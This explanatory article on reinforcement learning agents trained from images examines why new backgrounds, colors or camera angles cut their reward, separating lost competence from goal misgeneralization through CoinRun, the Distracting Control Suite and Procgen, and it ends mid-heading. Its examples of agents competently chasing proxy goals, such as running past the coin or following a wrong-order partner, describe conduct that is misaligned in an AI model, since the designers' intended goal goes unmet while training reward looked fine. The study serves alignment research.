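# Backgrounds, Colors and Visual Distractors in Reinforcement Learning: Lost Competence or a Wrong Goal?

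## How agents learn from pixels, and two ways they fail when the picture changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers use it to train video game players and robot controllers, and in much of this work the agent receives only images. Such agents often perform poorly when irrelevant visual details change. With a new background, a different color scheme or a video playing behind the scene, they can lose most of the reward they earned in training, even though the objects are in the same places and the rules have not changed.

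*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for failures of this kind, gives the common explanation that the agents exploit accidental correlations in the training images, such as background textures or color statistics. This explanation leaves open how the agents behave when they fail. An agent that fails against a new background might move aimlessly, or it might head purposefully for the wrong place.

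### From pixels to actions

At each step, the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The standard mathematical description of this process is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ (also called the dynamics) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

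A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training tries to find a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, one run of the task from start to finish. Many algorithms discount later rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

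An agent that learns from images never receives the latent state, which is the set of facts about the world that determine dynamics and reward, such as positions and velocities. It sees a picture that a renderer produces from that state, according to a rule called the observation kernel. The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ then chooses an action $a$ based on the observation $o$. The picture can contain far more numbers than the latent state. In a classic task, balancing a pole hinged on top of a cart, four numbers fix the latent state. For the same task, *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019) gives the agent a color image of 84 by 84 pixels, or 21,168 numbers. A still image also does not show speed, so experimenters often give the agent a few successive frames at once.

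A convolutional neural network usually turns pixels into actions. Its first layer slides small filters across the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of one color. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and the last layer outputs the action, or a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the filters to raise the return, but the reward doesn't indicate that the coin mattered and the sky behind it didn't. The sky is a nuisance feature, a part of the image that doesn't affect dynamics or reward. A distractor is an irrelevant visible element, such as a background video or an extra object. If a nuisance feature accompanies the right action throughout training, a network can rely on it without losing any reward.

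Two training algorithms recur in experiments on this problem. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting experience and making several passes of updates on it, with a clipping rule that discourages large changes to the policy in each round. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) describes soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses experience from earlier in training and encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for keeping its actions partly random. Results with either algorithm also depend on the seed, the random number that fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its training levels. Two runs that differ only in seed can produce different policies, so careful experiments repeat training with several seeds.

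### Four kinds of shift

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of related tasks as a contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context to the ordinary process. The context is a label or set of parameters that stays constant during an episode and may differ between episodes. It can set the world's appearance, layout, dynamics or reward. In a video game each level is one context, while in a physics simulation the context might be a friction coefficient together with a choice of colors. To test how an agent copes with change, the experimenter trains it on one set of contexts and measures its return on another.

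"Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training on the test contexts and no data from them in advance. Kirk and colleagues defend this rule because current algorithms often need too much data, or are too unsafe, to learn after deployment. The rule also helps the test measure what the agent learned in training, since an agent that kept learning could correct its mistakes before anyone recorded them. Researchers often summarize the results with the generalization gap, the return on the training contexts minus the return on the test contexts. Kirk and colleagues advise reading it alongside the test return, because an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

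Their survey sorts the differences between contexts into four kinds. They apply the scheme to self-driving cars, roughly as follows.

| Kind of shift | What differs at test time | Example for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The observation kernel | Other weather or light |
| State | The distribution of starting states, and so which states occur | Another city |
| Dynamics | The transition function | Another road surface |
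| Reward | The reward function | Another destination |

Most real changes fit more than one row of the table. Rain changes both the view through the windscreen and the grip of the tires, so when a self-driving car skids in the rain, either change may be the cause. "Appearance shift" here therefore means a change between training and test that alters only the observation kernel. The latent states, their starting distribution, the dynamics and the reward stay the same. Cherepanov and colleagues build this condition into their environment, where each visual setting has its own renderer but all settings share one transition function and one reward function. New backgrounds, recolored objects and moved cameras all satisfy the condition. If the new image still shows everything the agent needs, the actions that were right in each latent state before the shift are still right after it.

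Only ten of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues cataloged in their survey are clean tests of this sort, varying the observation alone. Across all 55, 42 vary the state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics, and most vary more than one of these. Kirk and colleagues attribute the popularity of state and observation changes to the fact that rearranging objects or altering the rendering is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

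### Two test beds

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first, in which the agent moves simulated bodies by applying forces and a physics engine computes the resulting motion. Most tasks reward a posture or a motion. The walker earns reward for holding its torso high and upright, and in some tasks also for moving forward. The cheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward in proportion to its forward speed, up to 10 meters per second. In the benchmark tasks, the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the total reward per episode, called the return, lies between 0 and 1,000. By default the agent receives a short list of measurements, but a software wrapper can replace these with images. *V-Simba* (2026) still treats the suite as a standard benchmark for control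 from images, though it excludes some tasks as too easy.

The original suite uses a common set of colors and textures for all its bodies. Later variants, including the Distracting Control Suite, keep the bodies and rewards but vary features such as colors and camera angles. This makes them convenient for studying appearance shifts. Running tasks are less useful for studying goals, because the reward depends on the body's own motion and there is no object in view that the agent could mistake for its target. Other tasks do include a target object, such as the reacher task, in which a two-jointed arm must put its tip inside a sphere.

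Procgen is a set of 16 simple video games that OpenAI released in December 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes how the games generate a practically endless supply of levels. A single number determines a whole level, including its layout, its artwork, and where and when enemies and other objects appear. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel color image and chooses among 15 actions. In the usual test, it trains on a limited set of levels (500 at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one) and then plays levels from the full range.

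Procgen changes layout and appearance together. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar pictures from that of unfamiliar terrain. Kirk and colleagues therefore list Procgen under both observation and state variation, and Cherepanov and colleagues criticize it for mixing the two.

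Procgen has options that reduce visual variety. One replaces the drawn backgrounds with plain black. Another restricts each game to a single theme, so that the walls in CoinRun, for example, keep the same style from level to level. A third replaces the artwork with single-color rectangles. By default, the version of Procgen in EnvPool, a library for running many environments in parallel, draws the backgrounds, leaves themes unrestricted and keeps the artwork. In *Accelerating Task Generalisation with Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies*, Cannon and Şimşek (2024) chose black backgrounds and a single theme to simplify learning and save computation. Levels still differ in layout under those settings, and a test on new levels comes much closer to a pure state shift.

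These switches matter when comparing results, because two experiments may both report scores on "CoinRun" even though one agent saw many backgrounds and the other saw only black. Researchers can remove all the backgrounds, but the standard options don't let them choose the background for a particular level or repaint one object without changing the rest. Finer tests of color or shape require changing the game's code.

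### Losing competence or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can earn low reward in an unfamiliar setting for two reasons. The usual distinction between them comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In a competence failure, which the paper calls a capability generalization failure, the agent no longer acts effectively toward any goal. For example, it gets stuck, runs into an enemy or falls over. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably, but toward something other than the intended goal, the one the designer's reward was meant to make it pursue.

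Their best-known example comes from CoinRun, a Procgen game. During training, they always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and made its way past obstacles and enemies to the right-hand end.

Running to the right was a proxy goal, an objective that earns high reward in training because it coincides there with the intended one. Langosco and colleagues define this kind of failure formally in terms of probabilities and suggest two conditions necessary for it. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work after the change, and some proxy must track the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test time. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real problem calls for varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. The conditions don't guarantee the failure,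 which also depends largely on which objective is easier for the network and its training algorithm to learn.

Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as potentially the more dangerous failure, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states far worse than the accidents an incompetent agent causes. The two failures may also need different remedies. If an agent can no longer make out the platforms, its designer would want to make its vision more robust, but better vision alone will not help an agent that sees the whole scene clearly and heads for the wrong object.

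The moved coin, though, is a state shift. The renderer drew the coin just as it had in training, but in a new place. There are reasons to think a change of appearance could produce the same kind of failure, and reasons to think it wouldn't. The filters that pick out the coin also pick out platforms and enemies, so a strange background could disrupt everything the agent does at once. But an agent that had learned to recognize its goal by color might keep all its skill at running and jumping, and use it to reach whatever now has that color.

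Suppose a programmer changes only CoinRun's renderer, so that coins appear gray and a harmless block appears gold. One agent runs into the first enemy. Another gets past every enemy on the way to the block and stays there. Since the coin is the only source of reward, both agents score zero, and their failures would look the same in a table of returns. Telling them apart requires a record of what each agent did, and sometimes a test that places two possible goals in different directions. Which of the two failures occurs when only the picture changes?

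## What a change of appearance alone can separate, in theory

A person watching the moved-coin test can see that the agent is heading for the end of the level. A general answer about appearance shifts needs a stricter criterion for deciding from recorded behavior whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. It also needs an account of how a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior, because a change of appearance alone may not separate some pairs of goals.

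### When behavior counts as pursuing a goal

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first is that a goal-directed agent chose the actions to earn some reward. The second is that the actions came from a device, a fixed rule that maps each observation to an action and has no goal, such as "turn left at every wall".

An observer knows neither the goal nor the rule in advance, so each explanation is a weighted average over many candidates:

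$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $R$ is a candidate reward function and $d$ is a candidate device. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each candidate was before seeing the trajectory. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ exceeds $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the agent was pursuing each $R$, which is proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$.

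Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, with "reach this square" as a candidate goal for every accessible square. They generated the paths by rule and trained no agents. Some paths led straight to the goal's old position after the goal had moved. Their negative log probability, where lower means a better fit, was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the method classed them as goal-directed. Other paths imitated a competence failure by wandering at random until they happened on a memorized route. Their values were 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and the method put the chance that an agent had produced them at about 7 percent.

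The definition separates clear cases in a toy world. Langosco and colleagues concede that it's hard to use elsewhere, because sensible weights over goals are difficult to choose and the sums quickly become intractable. In CoinRun, they instead counted how often the agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the requirement that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable if a little further tuning would make it perform that task well. If the agent isn't capable, they call the result a capability failure.

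"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes an agent that must visit colored spheres in the right order and can learn the order by following an expert partner. When the agent's observation was flipped vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When the expert was replaced with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and collected repeated penalties. The flip changed the observation's appearance without destroying information and caused a competence failure, while the change of partner caused goal misgeneralization with no change in rendering. One example of each doesn't establish a rule, but there is a theoretical reason to expect something like this pattern.

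### How a proxy comes apart from the reward

Langosco and colleagues propose that goal misgeneralization requires both varied training and a proxy that tracks reward in training but not at test. Without varied training, they argue, algorithms tend to memorize action sequences that fail under any change, leaving the agent without the skill to pursue even a wrong goal. They consider the proxy necessary because a misgeneralizing agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it pursues must have correlated with reward there. They expect agents to prefer proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal does, or that give more frequent feedback.

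An appearance shift comes after training, so it doesn't affect how varied the training was. What matters is therefore whether it can separate a proxy from the reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes such a separation precisely. Its setup has a family of levels, a true goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde R$, both reward functions defined on states and actions. In its running example, a mouse is in a maze, the true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach a certain corner.

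They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. Training there never penalizes a mouse that takes the shortest path to the corner. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the true goal. For example, if the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing.

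A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is then a change in how often $C$-distinguishing levels occur. They make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels in training and a larger share $\beta$ in deployment, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a shift makes goal misgeneralization possible under ordinary training, which aims to maximize average return but in practice stops slightly short. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some acceptable policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, that policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment. The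 proof constructs one such policy but doesn't show that training will find it, because the theorem doesn't cover which policies a particular network or algorithm tends to learn. The paper is mainly about a training method meant to rule such policies out.

### A new renderer acts only through the agent's choices

The other ingredient is a theorem by Cherepanov and colleagues about what an appearance shift can do to behavior. They write $\xi$ for a visual setting, such as a choice of background and colors, and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability that the renderer turns latent state $s$ into image $o$ under that setting. The agent has a memoryless policy $\pi(a \mid o)$, so its action depends only on the current image. Averaging over the images that a state can produce gives the induced state policy:

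$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_{o} O_\xi(o \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid o)$$

Suppose a flickering lamp makes a cliff edge look bright half the time and dark half the time, and the agent jumps with probability 0.9 when the edge is bright and 0.3 when it is dark. Averaged over all possible images, its induced probability of jumping at that edge is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. If the lamp goes out for good, the probability falls to 0.3. The network is the same in both situations, but someone who could see only the latent states would conclude that the policy had changed.

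Let $\mathcal{M}_\xi$ be the task as seen through renderer $\xi$, let $\mathcal{M}$ be the same task with its latent state in full view, and let $J$ be expected discounted return. The theorem is

$$J(\pi; \mathcal{M}_\xi) = J(\pi_\xi; \mathcal{M})$$

The proof follows one step of the game. The renderer samples an image from the current state, the policy samples an action from the image, and the dynamics sample the next state from the current state and the action. The next state doesn't depend directly on the image, so the image can affect the future only through the action. Averaging over images gives the action probabilities $\pi_\xi(a \mid s)$. The image-based game and the latent game therefore have the same starting distribution, action probabilities and transitions, so every sequence of states and actions has the same probability in both. Return is a function of that sequence, so its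 expected value is also the same, as are the expected distance the agent travels and its probability of finishing the level.

Therefore, any loss of return after a change of renderer is exactly the difference in return between two state policies, $\pi_\xi$ and $\pi_{\xi'}$, in the same task. The theorem does not determine how the new policy behaves, so the agent could wander aimlessly or go efficiently to the wrong place.

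The result depends on the image being drawn anew from the current state at every step. Suppose a game's background is set to blue or red at the start of each episode and stays that color, and the agent always walks left against blue and right against red. Averaging over the two colors gives a state policy that steps left or right with equal chance and tends to stay near the start, which the real agent never does. This can be fixed by treating each background as a separate renderer, applying the theorem to each, and averaging the returns afterward. Cherepanov and colleagues define performance over a set of visual settings this way.

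Memory causes a similar difficulty, which their theorem doesn't cover. A recurrent network carries forward a summary of earlier images, so its action in a given state can depend on how previous states looked. It can therefore act differently on two visits to the same square, in which case no single table $\pi_\xi(a \mid s)$ describes its behavior.

A weaker result holds for agents with memory, by the same reasoning. The dynamics and the reward still don't depend on the picture, so a new renderer can change the return only by changing the agent's actions. But the induced policy now depends on the whole history of states and actions, $\pi_\xi(a_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$. If the agent sees only a short stack of frames and the renderer is deterministic, the last few states are enough. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in CoinRun and in mazes had neither recurrent networks nor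 stacked frames, so the original theorem applies to them.

### What repainting can and cannot reveal

The theorem and the definition of a proxy-distinguishing shift together imply something that neither paper states. The argument below is an inference from their results, and no one has reviewed it.

A proxy can be a function of latent state, such as "go to the corner" when the cheese lay in the corner in every training maze. A new renderer moves neither the cheese nor the corner, so any state policy that was best for reaching the corner is still best and still collects the cheese. Every non-distinguishing level therefore remains non-distinguishing. An appearance shift also doesn't change how often each underlying level occurs, so the share of distinguishing levels is the same at test as in training. A proxy-distinguishing shift requires a larger share at test, so an appearance shift cannot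 be proxy-distinguishing when the proxy depends only on latent state.

When only the colors change, a mouse that learned to go to the corner still walks there, collects the cheese and keeps its full return if it can make out the walls and the corner. If the new colors confuse it, it wanders and loses reward through incompetence. Neither outcome reveals its wrong goal, so a perfect score across fifty new backgrounds would not be evidence that the mouse had learned to seek cheese.

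Langosco and colleagues state their condition more loosely, in terms of correlation between proxy and reward. That correlation might weaken even when only the appearance changes, because a confused mouse visits different states from the ones it visited in training. But goal misgeneralization also requires the mouse to pursue the proxy competently, and a mouse that competently pursues the corner still reaches the cheese.

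The argument changes if the agent recognizes its target by a visual feature. "Go to the yellow thing" picks out an object only once a renderer has assigned the colors. The yellow thing is the target under one renderer but may be something else under another, even though the latent state is the same. Changing the renderer can leave the feature on the target, remove it from the scene, or move it to a rival object.

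A made-up example shows the difference. An agent starts on the fourth square from the left in a corridor of nine squares. A line lies on the leftmost square, three steps away, and a gem lies on the rightmost square, five steps away. Reaching the line earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The gem gives no reward and has no effect, and stepping into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9 and there is no time limit. During training, the renderer always drew the line in yellow and the gem in red, but the two objects swapped ends from level to level, so neither direction reliably led to the line.

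Suppose the agent learned to approach whatever is yellow. With the training colors, it walks left and collects the reward on its third step, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The table gives its return under three new renderings of the same corridor. In the row where nothing is yellow, the agent is assumed to step left or right at random.

| Rendering at test | Yellow object | Chance that the first step is toward the line | Return |
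|---|---|---|---|
| Walls green, objects as before | Line | 1 | 0.81 |
| Line gray, gem red | None | 0.5 | about 0.28 |
| Line red, gem yellow | Gem | 0 | 0 |

Repainting the walls leaves the target line yellow, so the agent still reaches it, but this doesn't show whether it was following the color or the shape. Painting the line gray removes the color the agent steers by, so it reaches the line only by luck. This is a competence failure, even if the agent could still walk well toward a yellow object. When the line and the gem swap colors, the agent goes straight to the gem and stays there, so only this change produces capable pursuit of the wrong goal.

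In the theorem's terms, one pixel policy induces three state policies, one for each rendering. At the starting square, the probability of stepping left is 1 with green walls, 0.5 with the gray line and 0 after the swap. An agent that had learned to recognize the line by its shape would step left with probability 1 and earn a return of 0.81 under all three renderings, provided that the new colors didn't disturb its recognition of shape.

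The returns are a poor way to tell a wrong goal from lost competence. The agent that consistently heads for the wrong target earns less than the one that wanders, and a different layout can hide the mistake entirely. If the gem lay beyond a fourth square on the left, with the line in between, an agent heading for the yellow gem would reach the line on the way and collect its 0.81. A test therefore has to place the line and the gem so that approaching one means moving away from the other.

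The corridor is also too simple for the formal comparison of agents and devices. The rule "always step right" explains a walk to the gem as well as any goal does. In a winding maze, a rule that reacts only to the adjacent square would rarely produce a direct route to the gem, so a goal would explain such a route better.

### States that look alike

One assumption in this argument is that the agent still reads the latent state correctly from the new picture, or else gets lost. A renderer can also make one state look exactly like another. If state $s$ under the new renderer produces the image that state $s'$ produced under the old one, a memoryless agent does in $s$ whatever it used to do in $s'$:

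$$\pi_{\xi'}(a \mid s) = \pi_\xi(a \mid s')$$

Often a change of appearance only disorients the agent. If the image of the corridor is mirrored, an agent that sees its target on the right steps right, sees itself move left, and never arrives. The sphere-visiting agent similarly got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its observation.

Some look-alikes are worse, because they mislead even a mouse that learned exactly the intended goal. Suppose a new renderer leaves the real cheese undrawn and draws cheese on an empty square. The mouse would take the shortest path to the false cheese and get no reward. Similarly, a renderer that made the wrong corner look like the trained one would send a corner-seeking mouse there, so a proxy that depends only on latent state can also lead a mouse confidently to the wrong place.

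Under the definition of Langosco and colleagues, both mice show goal misgeneralization, because their reward is low and their paths are clearly goal-directed. Under the extra requirement of Shah and colleagues, the cheese-seeker's failure counts as one of capability, because the picture no longer shows where the cheese is and a little tuning wouldn't enable the mouse to find it. This classification seems better for choosing a remedy, since the cheese-seeking mouse already has the right goal and needs an accurate picture.

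The claim that a new renderer doesn't change which policies are best is also weaker when different states look alike. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat partial observability by considering only policies that give the same output in situations the agent can't tell apart, and the renderer determines which situations those are. Suppose two levels are equally common, one with the target on the left and one with it on the right, and a new renderer draws them identically. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 on the left and 2 on the right under the true goal, and the reverse under the proxy. Within either level, the best policy for the proxy is also the best for the true goal. Once the levels look the same, the agent has to choose one direction for both, and the best choice is left for the proxy but right for the true goal, so changing only the renderer has separated the two goals.

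The derivation therefore covers renderings that keep distinct states distinct and don't imitate old images of other states. A new background usually meets this condition, but heavy blur, darkness and distractors that copy an important object may not. If a distractor copies the agent's body, for example, a feature that located the agent, rather than the target, may now locate the copy. An agent that times its jumps by the copy's position will mostly fall into holes, so a misplaced feature can cause incompetence as well as a wrong goal.

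### Whether color belongs to the state or the picture

The corridor example treated color as part of the picture rather than the state, which fits awkwardly with the formal definitions. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues both define goals as reward functions on states and actions. If color is not part of the state, "go to the yellow thing" isn't a goal in their sense, and the color swap can't be a proxy-distinguishing shift for it. If color is part of the state, "go to the yellow thing" is an ordinary proxy. The training levels, with their yellow lines, are then non-distinguishing for it and the test level with a yellow gem is distinguishing, so the definition fits. But the swap then changes which states occur, so it is a state shift and no longer an appearance shift.

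The framework in the survey by Kirk and colleagues permits either reading. They define the full state as an underlying state paired with the context, so if the context includes the colors, color is formally part of the full state even when it affects only the image. They also describe a stricter structure, the block Markov decision process, in which a smaller latent state behind the rich observations reproduces the world's behavior. Color would not be part of that smaller state if it had no effect on dynamics or reward.

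This suggests a test, which is to repaint the object and see whether the transitions or the reward change. In the corridor neither changes, because the reward is attached to the line whatever its color, so color affects only the picture.

The test can still lead to a conclusion that the designer would reject. During training, rewarding the agent for touching lines gives the same results as rewarding it for touching yellow objects. If the designer wanted yellow things but wrote a program that rewards lines, an agent that walks to the yellow gem is doing what the designer had in mind. In Langosco and colleagues' maze test, the agent chooses between a yellow gem and a red line, and they count choosing the gem as goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines. Their test also changes more than appearance, since the training mazes held one object and the test mazes held two. They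 classify it as "observation ambiguity", meaning that several visible features identified the goal in training but no longer belonged to the same object at test.

The agent takes the same path whether we treat color as part of the latent state or only as part of the image. On each test trajectory, it walks efficiently to a particular square, and "reach this square" is already among the candidate goals in the grid-world version of the definition. The behavior therefore counts as goal-directed either way, and only the description of the goal depends on where color belongs. In terms of the latent state, the agent pursued the line in training and the gem at test, while in terms of the image, it pursued the yellow object throughout. The second description mentions something outside the latent state, but there is good reason to prefer it because it is shorter and lets us predict what the agent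 will do under the next set of colors.

### Imperfect detectors and hidden fallbacks

The three things that can happen to a visual feature are also less distinct in a trained network, because a network responds to yellow by degrees. After the yellow line has turned gray, an orange key might be the closest match, and the agent could head for it with full competence. Whether the feature has disappeared or moved to a rival object then depends on how close to yellow a color must be for the network to respond to it, which the designer usually doesn't know.

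The agent may also have a fallback that training never exposed. Suppose it learned to approach a yellow object when it sees one and otherwise go to the top right corner. If every training image contained a yellow object, the second half of the rule never affected the agent's reward, so training could not have corrected it. Painting the line gray would then send the agent purposefully to the corner. This looks like goal misgeneralization, although the feature has vanished and no other object has acquired it. The argument still holds if the whole conditional rule is treated as the proxy, since the rule leads to the line before the shift and to the corner after it. But an experimenter who removes a feature can't assume that the agent will behave aimlessly.

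The derivation is therefore better at ruling things out than at predicting what a given agent will do. If a new rendering keeps the states distinguishable and preserves the target's identifying features, a drop in return points to lost competence. A test that changes only the picture generally has to give the agent something else to aim at before it can expose a wrong goal. Running tasks offer no alternative target, and neither does KAGE-Env, a platform game that Cherepanov and colleagues built for their benchmark and that rewards forward progress.

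## Benchmarks that measure lost reward under new backgrounds, colors and cameras

The most direct way to study an appearance shift is to change how a familiar task looks and measure how much return the agent loses. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this as averaging a policy's return over contexts that differ only in rendering. Such benchmarks provide strong evidence that unfamiliar visuals reduce return. Whether they can also show that an agent has learned the wrong goal depends on the tasks they use.

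### How the Distracting Control Suite alters the picture

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds visual distractions to the DeepMind Control Suite by changing colors, changing the camera pose and playing videos in the background. The software alters the scene just before it is rendered, without changing the physics. A difficulty scale from 0 to 1 sets the size of the color and camera changes.

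For colors, the software shifts the red, green and blue values of every body by random amounts at the start of each episode. The scale is the largest shift allowed, as a fraction of a channel's full range.

The camera moves over part of a dome in front of the body. At scale $\beta$, its sideways angle, elevation and roll can each change by up to $90\beta$ degrees, and its distance can range from $1 - 0.5\beta$ to $1 + 1.5\beta$ times the original. For example, a scale of 0.2 allows turns of up to 18 degrees and distances from 0.9 to 1.3 times the original. The camera keeps pointing at the body or, in tasks with a fixed camera, at the body's starting position.

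The backgrounds come from DAVIS 2017, a collection of short videos that computer vision researchers use to test object tracking. The difficulty usually depends on the number of videos, up to 60. A solid floor would hide much of the video, so Stone and colleagues made it invisible in the reacher task and mostly transparent in three others. They kept it solid for the cheetah and the walker, where they considered it relevant to the task.

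Each distraction has a static and a dynamic setting. In the static setting, the colors, the camera pose and a single video frame stay fixed throughout an episode and change only between episodes. In the dynamic setting, the colors drift, the camera moves and the video plays, reversing direction at its first and last frames so that the picture never jumps.

The experiments cover six tasks: catching a ball in a cup, swinging up a pole on a cart, running with the cheetah, spinning a hinged body with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, and walking with the walker. Each agent trained for 500,000 environment steps and then played 100 test episodes, with five seeds per task. The agents used either soft actor-critic (SAC) or QT-Opt, which estimates the future return of each action and searches for the action with the highest estimate. Stone and colleagues added random cropping to both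 algorithms, which trains the network on randomly trimmed copies of its images. The RAD version uses one crop per image, and the DrQ version averages over two.

### When the distractions are new to the agent

In tests without distractions, the agents with cropping averaged between 801 and 836 points out of 1,000 across the six tasks, and SAC with RAD had the highest average. Without cropping, SAC averaged only 265 in these tests and QT-Opt only 372.

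Stone and colleagues then tested these agents, which had trained only on clean images, on one kind of distraction at a time. The best agents lost half their score at a color scale of 0.6 and at a camera scale of 0.2. To vary the strength of the background distraction, the researchers blended a video with the original backdrop. The best agents lost half their score before the video made up a tenth of the mixture, when a person would still see almost the original scene.

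Whether the distraction moved or stayed still made little difference. These agents had seen only one background, so a single unfamiliar frame was enough to disrupt them.

### When the agent trains among distractions

A second set of experiments included the distractions in training as well. This helped with camera changes and especially with backgrounds, but hardly at all with colors.

Stone and colleagues also combined all three distractions into a benchmark with two levels. The easy level uses four background videos and a scale of 0.1 for colors and camera, and the medium level uses eight videos and a scale of 0.2. The table gives the scores of SAC with RAD in the static setting.

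| Task | No distractions | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 962 | 129 | 96 |
| Cart and pole, swing up | 843 | 360 | 272 |
| Cheetah, run | 515 | 72 | 21 |
| Finger, spin | 976 | 370 | 169 |
| Reacher, easy | 962 | 102 | 93 |
| Walker, walk | 762 | 60 | 25 |
| Mean | 836 | 182 | 113 |

QT-Opt with RAD lost less reward, falling from 820 to 317 and then to 165. The two algorithms had scored about the same on clean images, so a ranking from the original suite doesn't carry over to images with distractors.

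For comparison, Stone and colleagues trained blind agents using the medium settings, but with the camera facing backward so that nothing relevant was in view. A blind agent still collects some reward because some movements occasionally earn it by chance. At the medium level with moving distractions, the agents that could see barely beat the blind ones.

The three distractions together also lower the score more than their separate effects predict. If each one independently removed a fixed share of the score, the remaining shares would multiply. For SAC with RAD at the easy static level, the camera alone left 0.79 of the clean score, colors alone 0.74 and backgrounds alone 0.41. The product is 0.24, and the measured share was 0.22. The difference was often larger with moving distractions. At the easy level, QT-Opt with DrQ kept 0.33 of its score, compared with a product of 0.65. The measured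 share was below the product in all 16 combinations of algorithm, level and setting that the paper compares.

These are the benchmark's best-known results, but they don't measure generalization, because the agents met the same kinds of distraction in training and testing. They scored badly because they never learned the task well under those conditions, so the fall from 836 to 182 can't be a case of goal misgeneralization, which only the tests on new distractions could reveal.

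### Why more videos helped only up to a point

Stone and colleagues trained agents with different numbers of background videos, then tested them on 30 videos from a separate part of the DAVIS collection. As the number of training videos grew, the score on the training videos fell, while the score on unseen videos rose at first and then leveled off.

Stone and colleagues don't explain the plateau, but two opposing effects would produce it. An agent that trains on many backgrounds can depend less on any one of them, which helps it with new ones. But it also has a harder task to learn in the same 500,000 steps, which makes it worse at controlling the body against any background, old or new. The falling score on the training videos fits this account, as does their finding that agents trained with moving distractions scored higher than agents trained with static ones. They suggest this may be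 because a playing video provides many different frames in each episode.

Results from Procgen support the idea that variety makes learning harder. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ko and Ok (2022) trained agents on Heist, a game in which the player collects keys to open locks and reach a gem. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) on 15 backgrounds scored 6.53 on them, while agents trained on a single background scored about 9 on that one. Another agent first learned the game on one background, then learned to respond the same way to recolored images. It scored 8.15 on the same 15 backgrounds, so they weren't too confusing to play against. The difficulty seems to have been learning the game and learning to ignore the backgrounds at the same time.

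### Separating the floor from the sky

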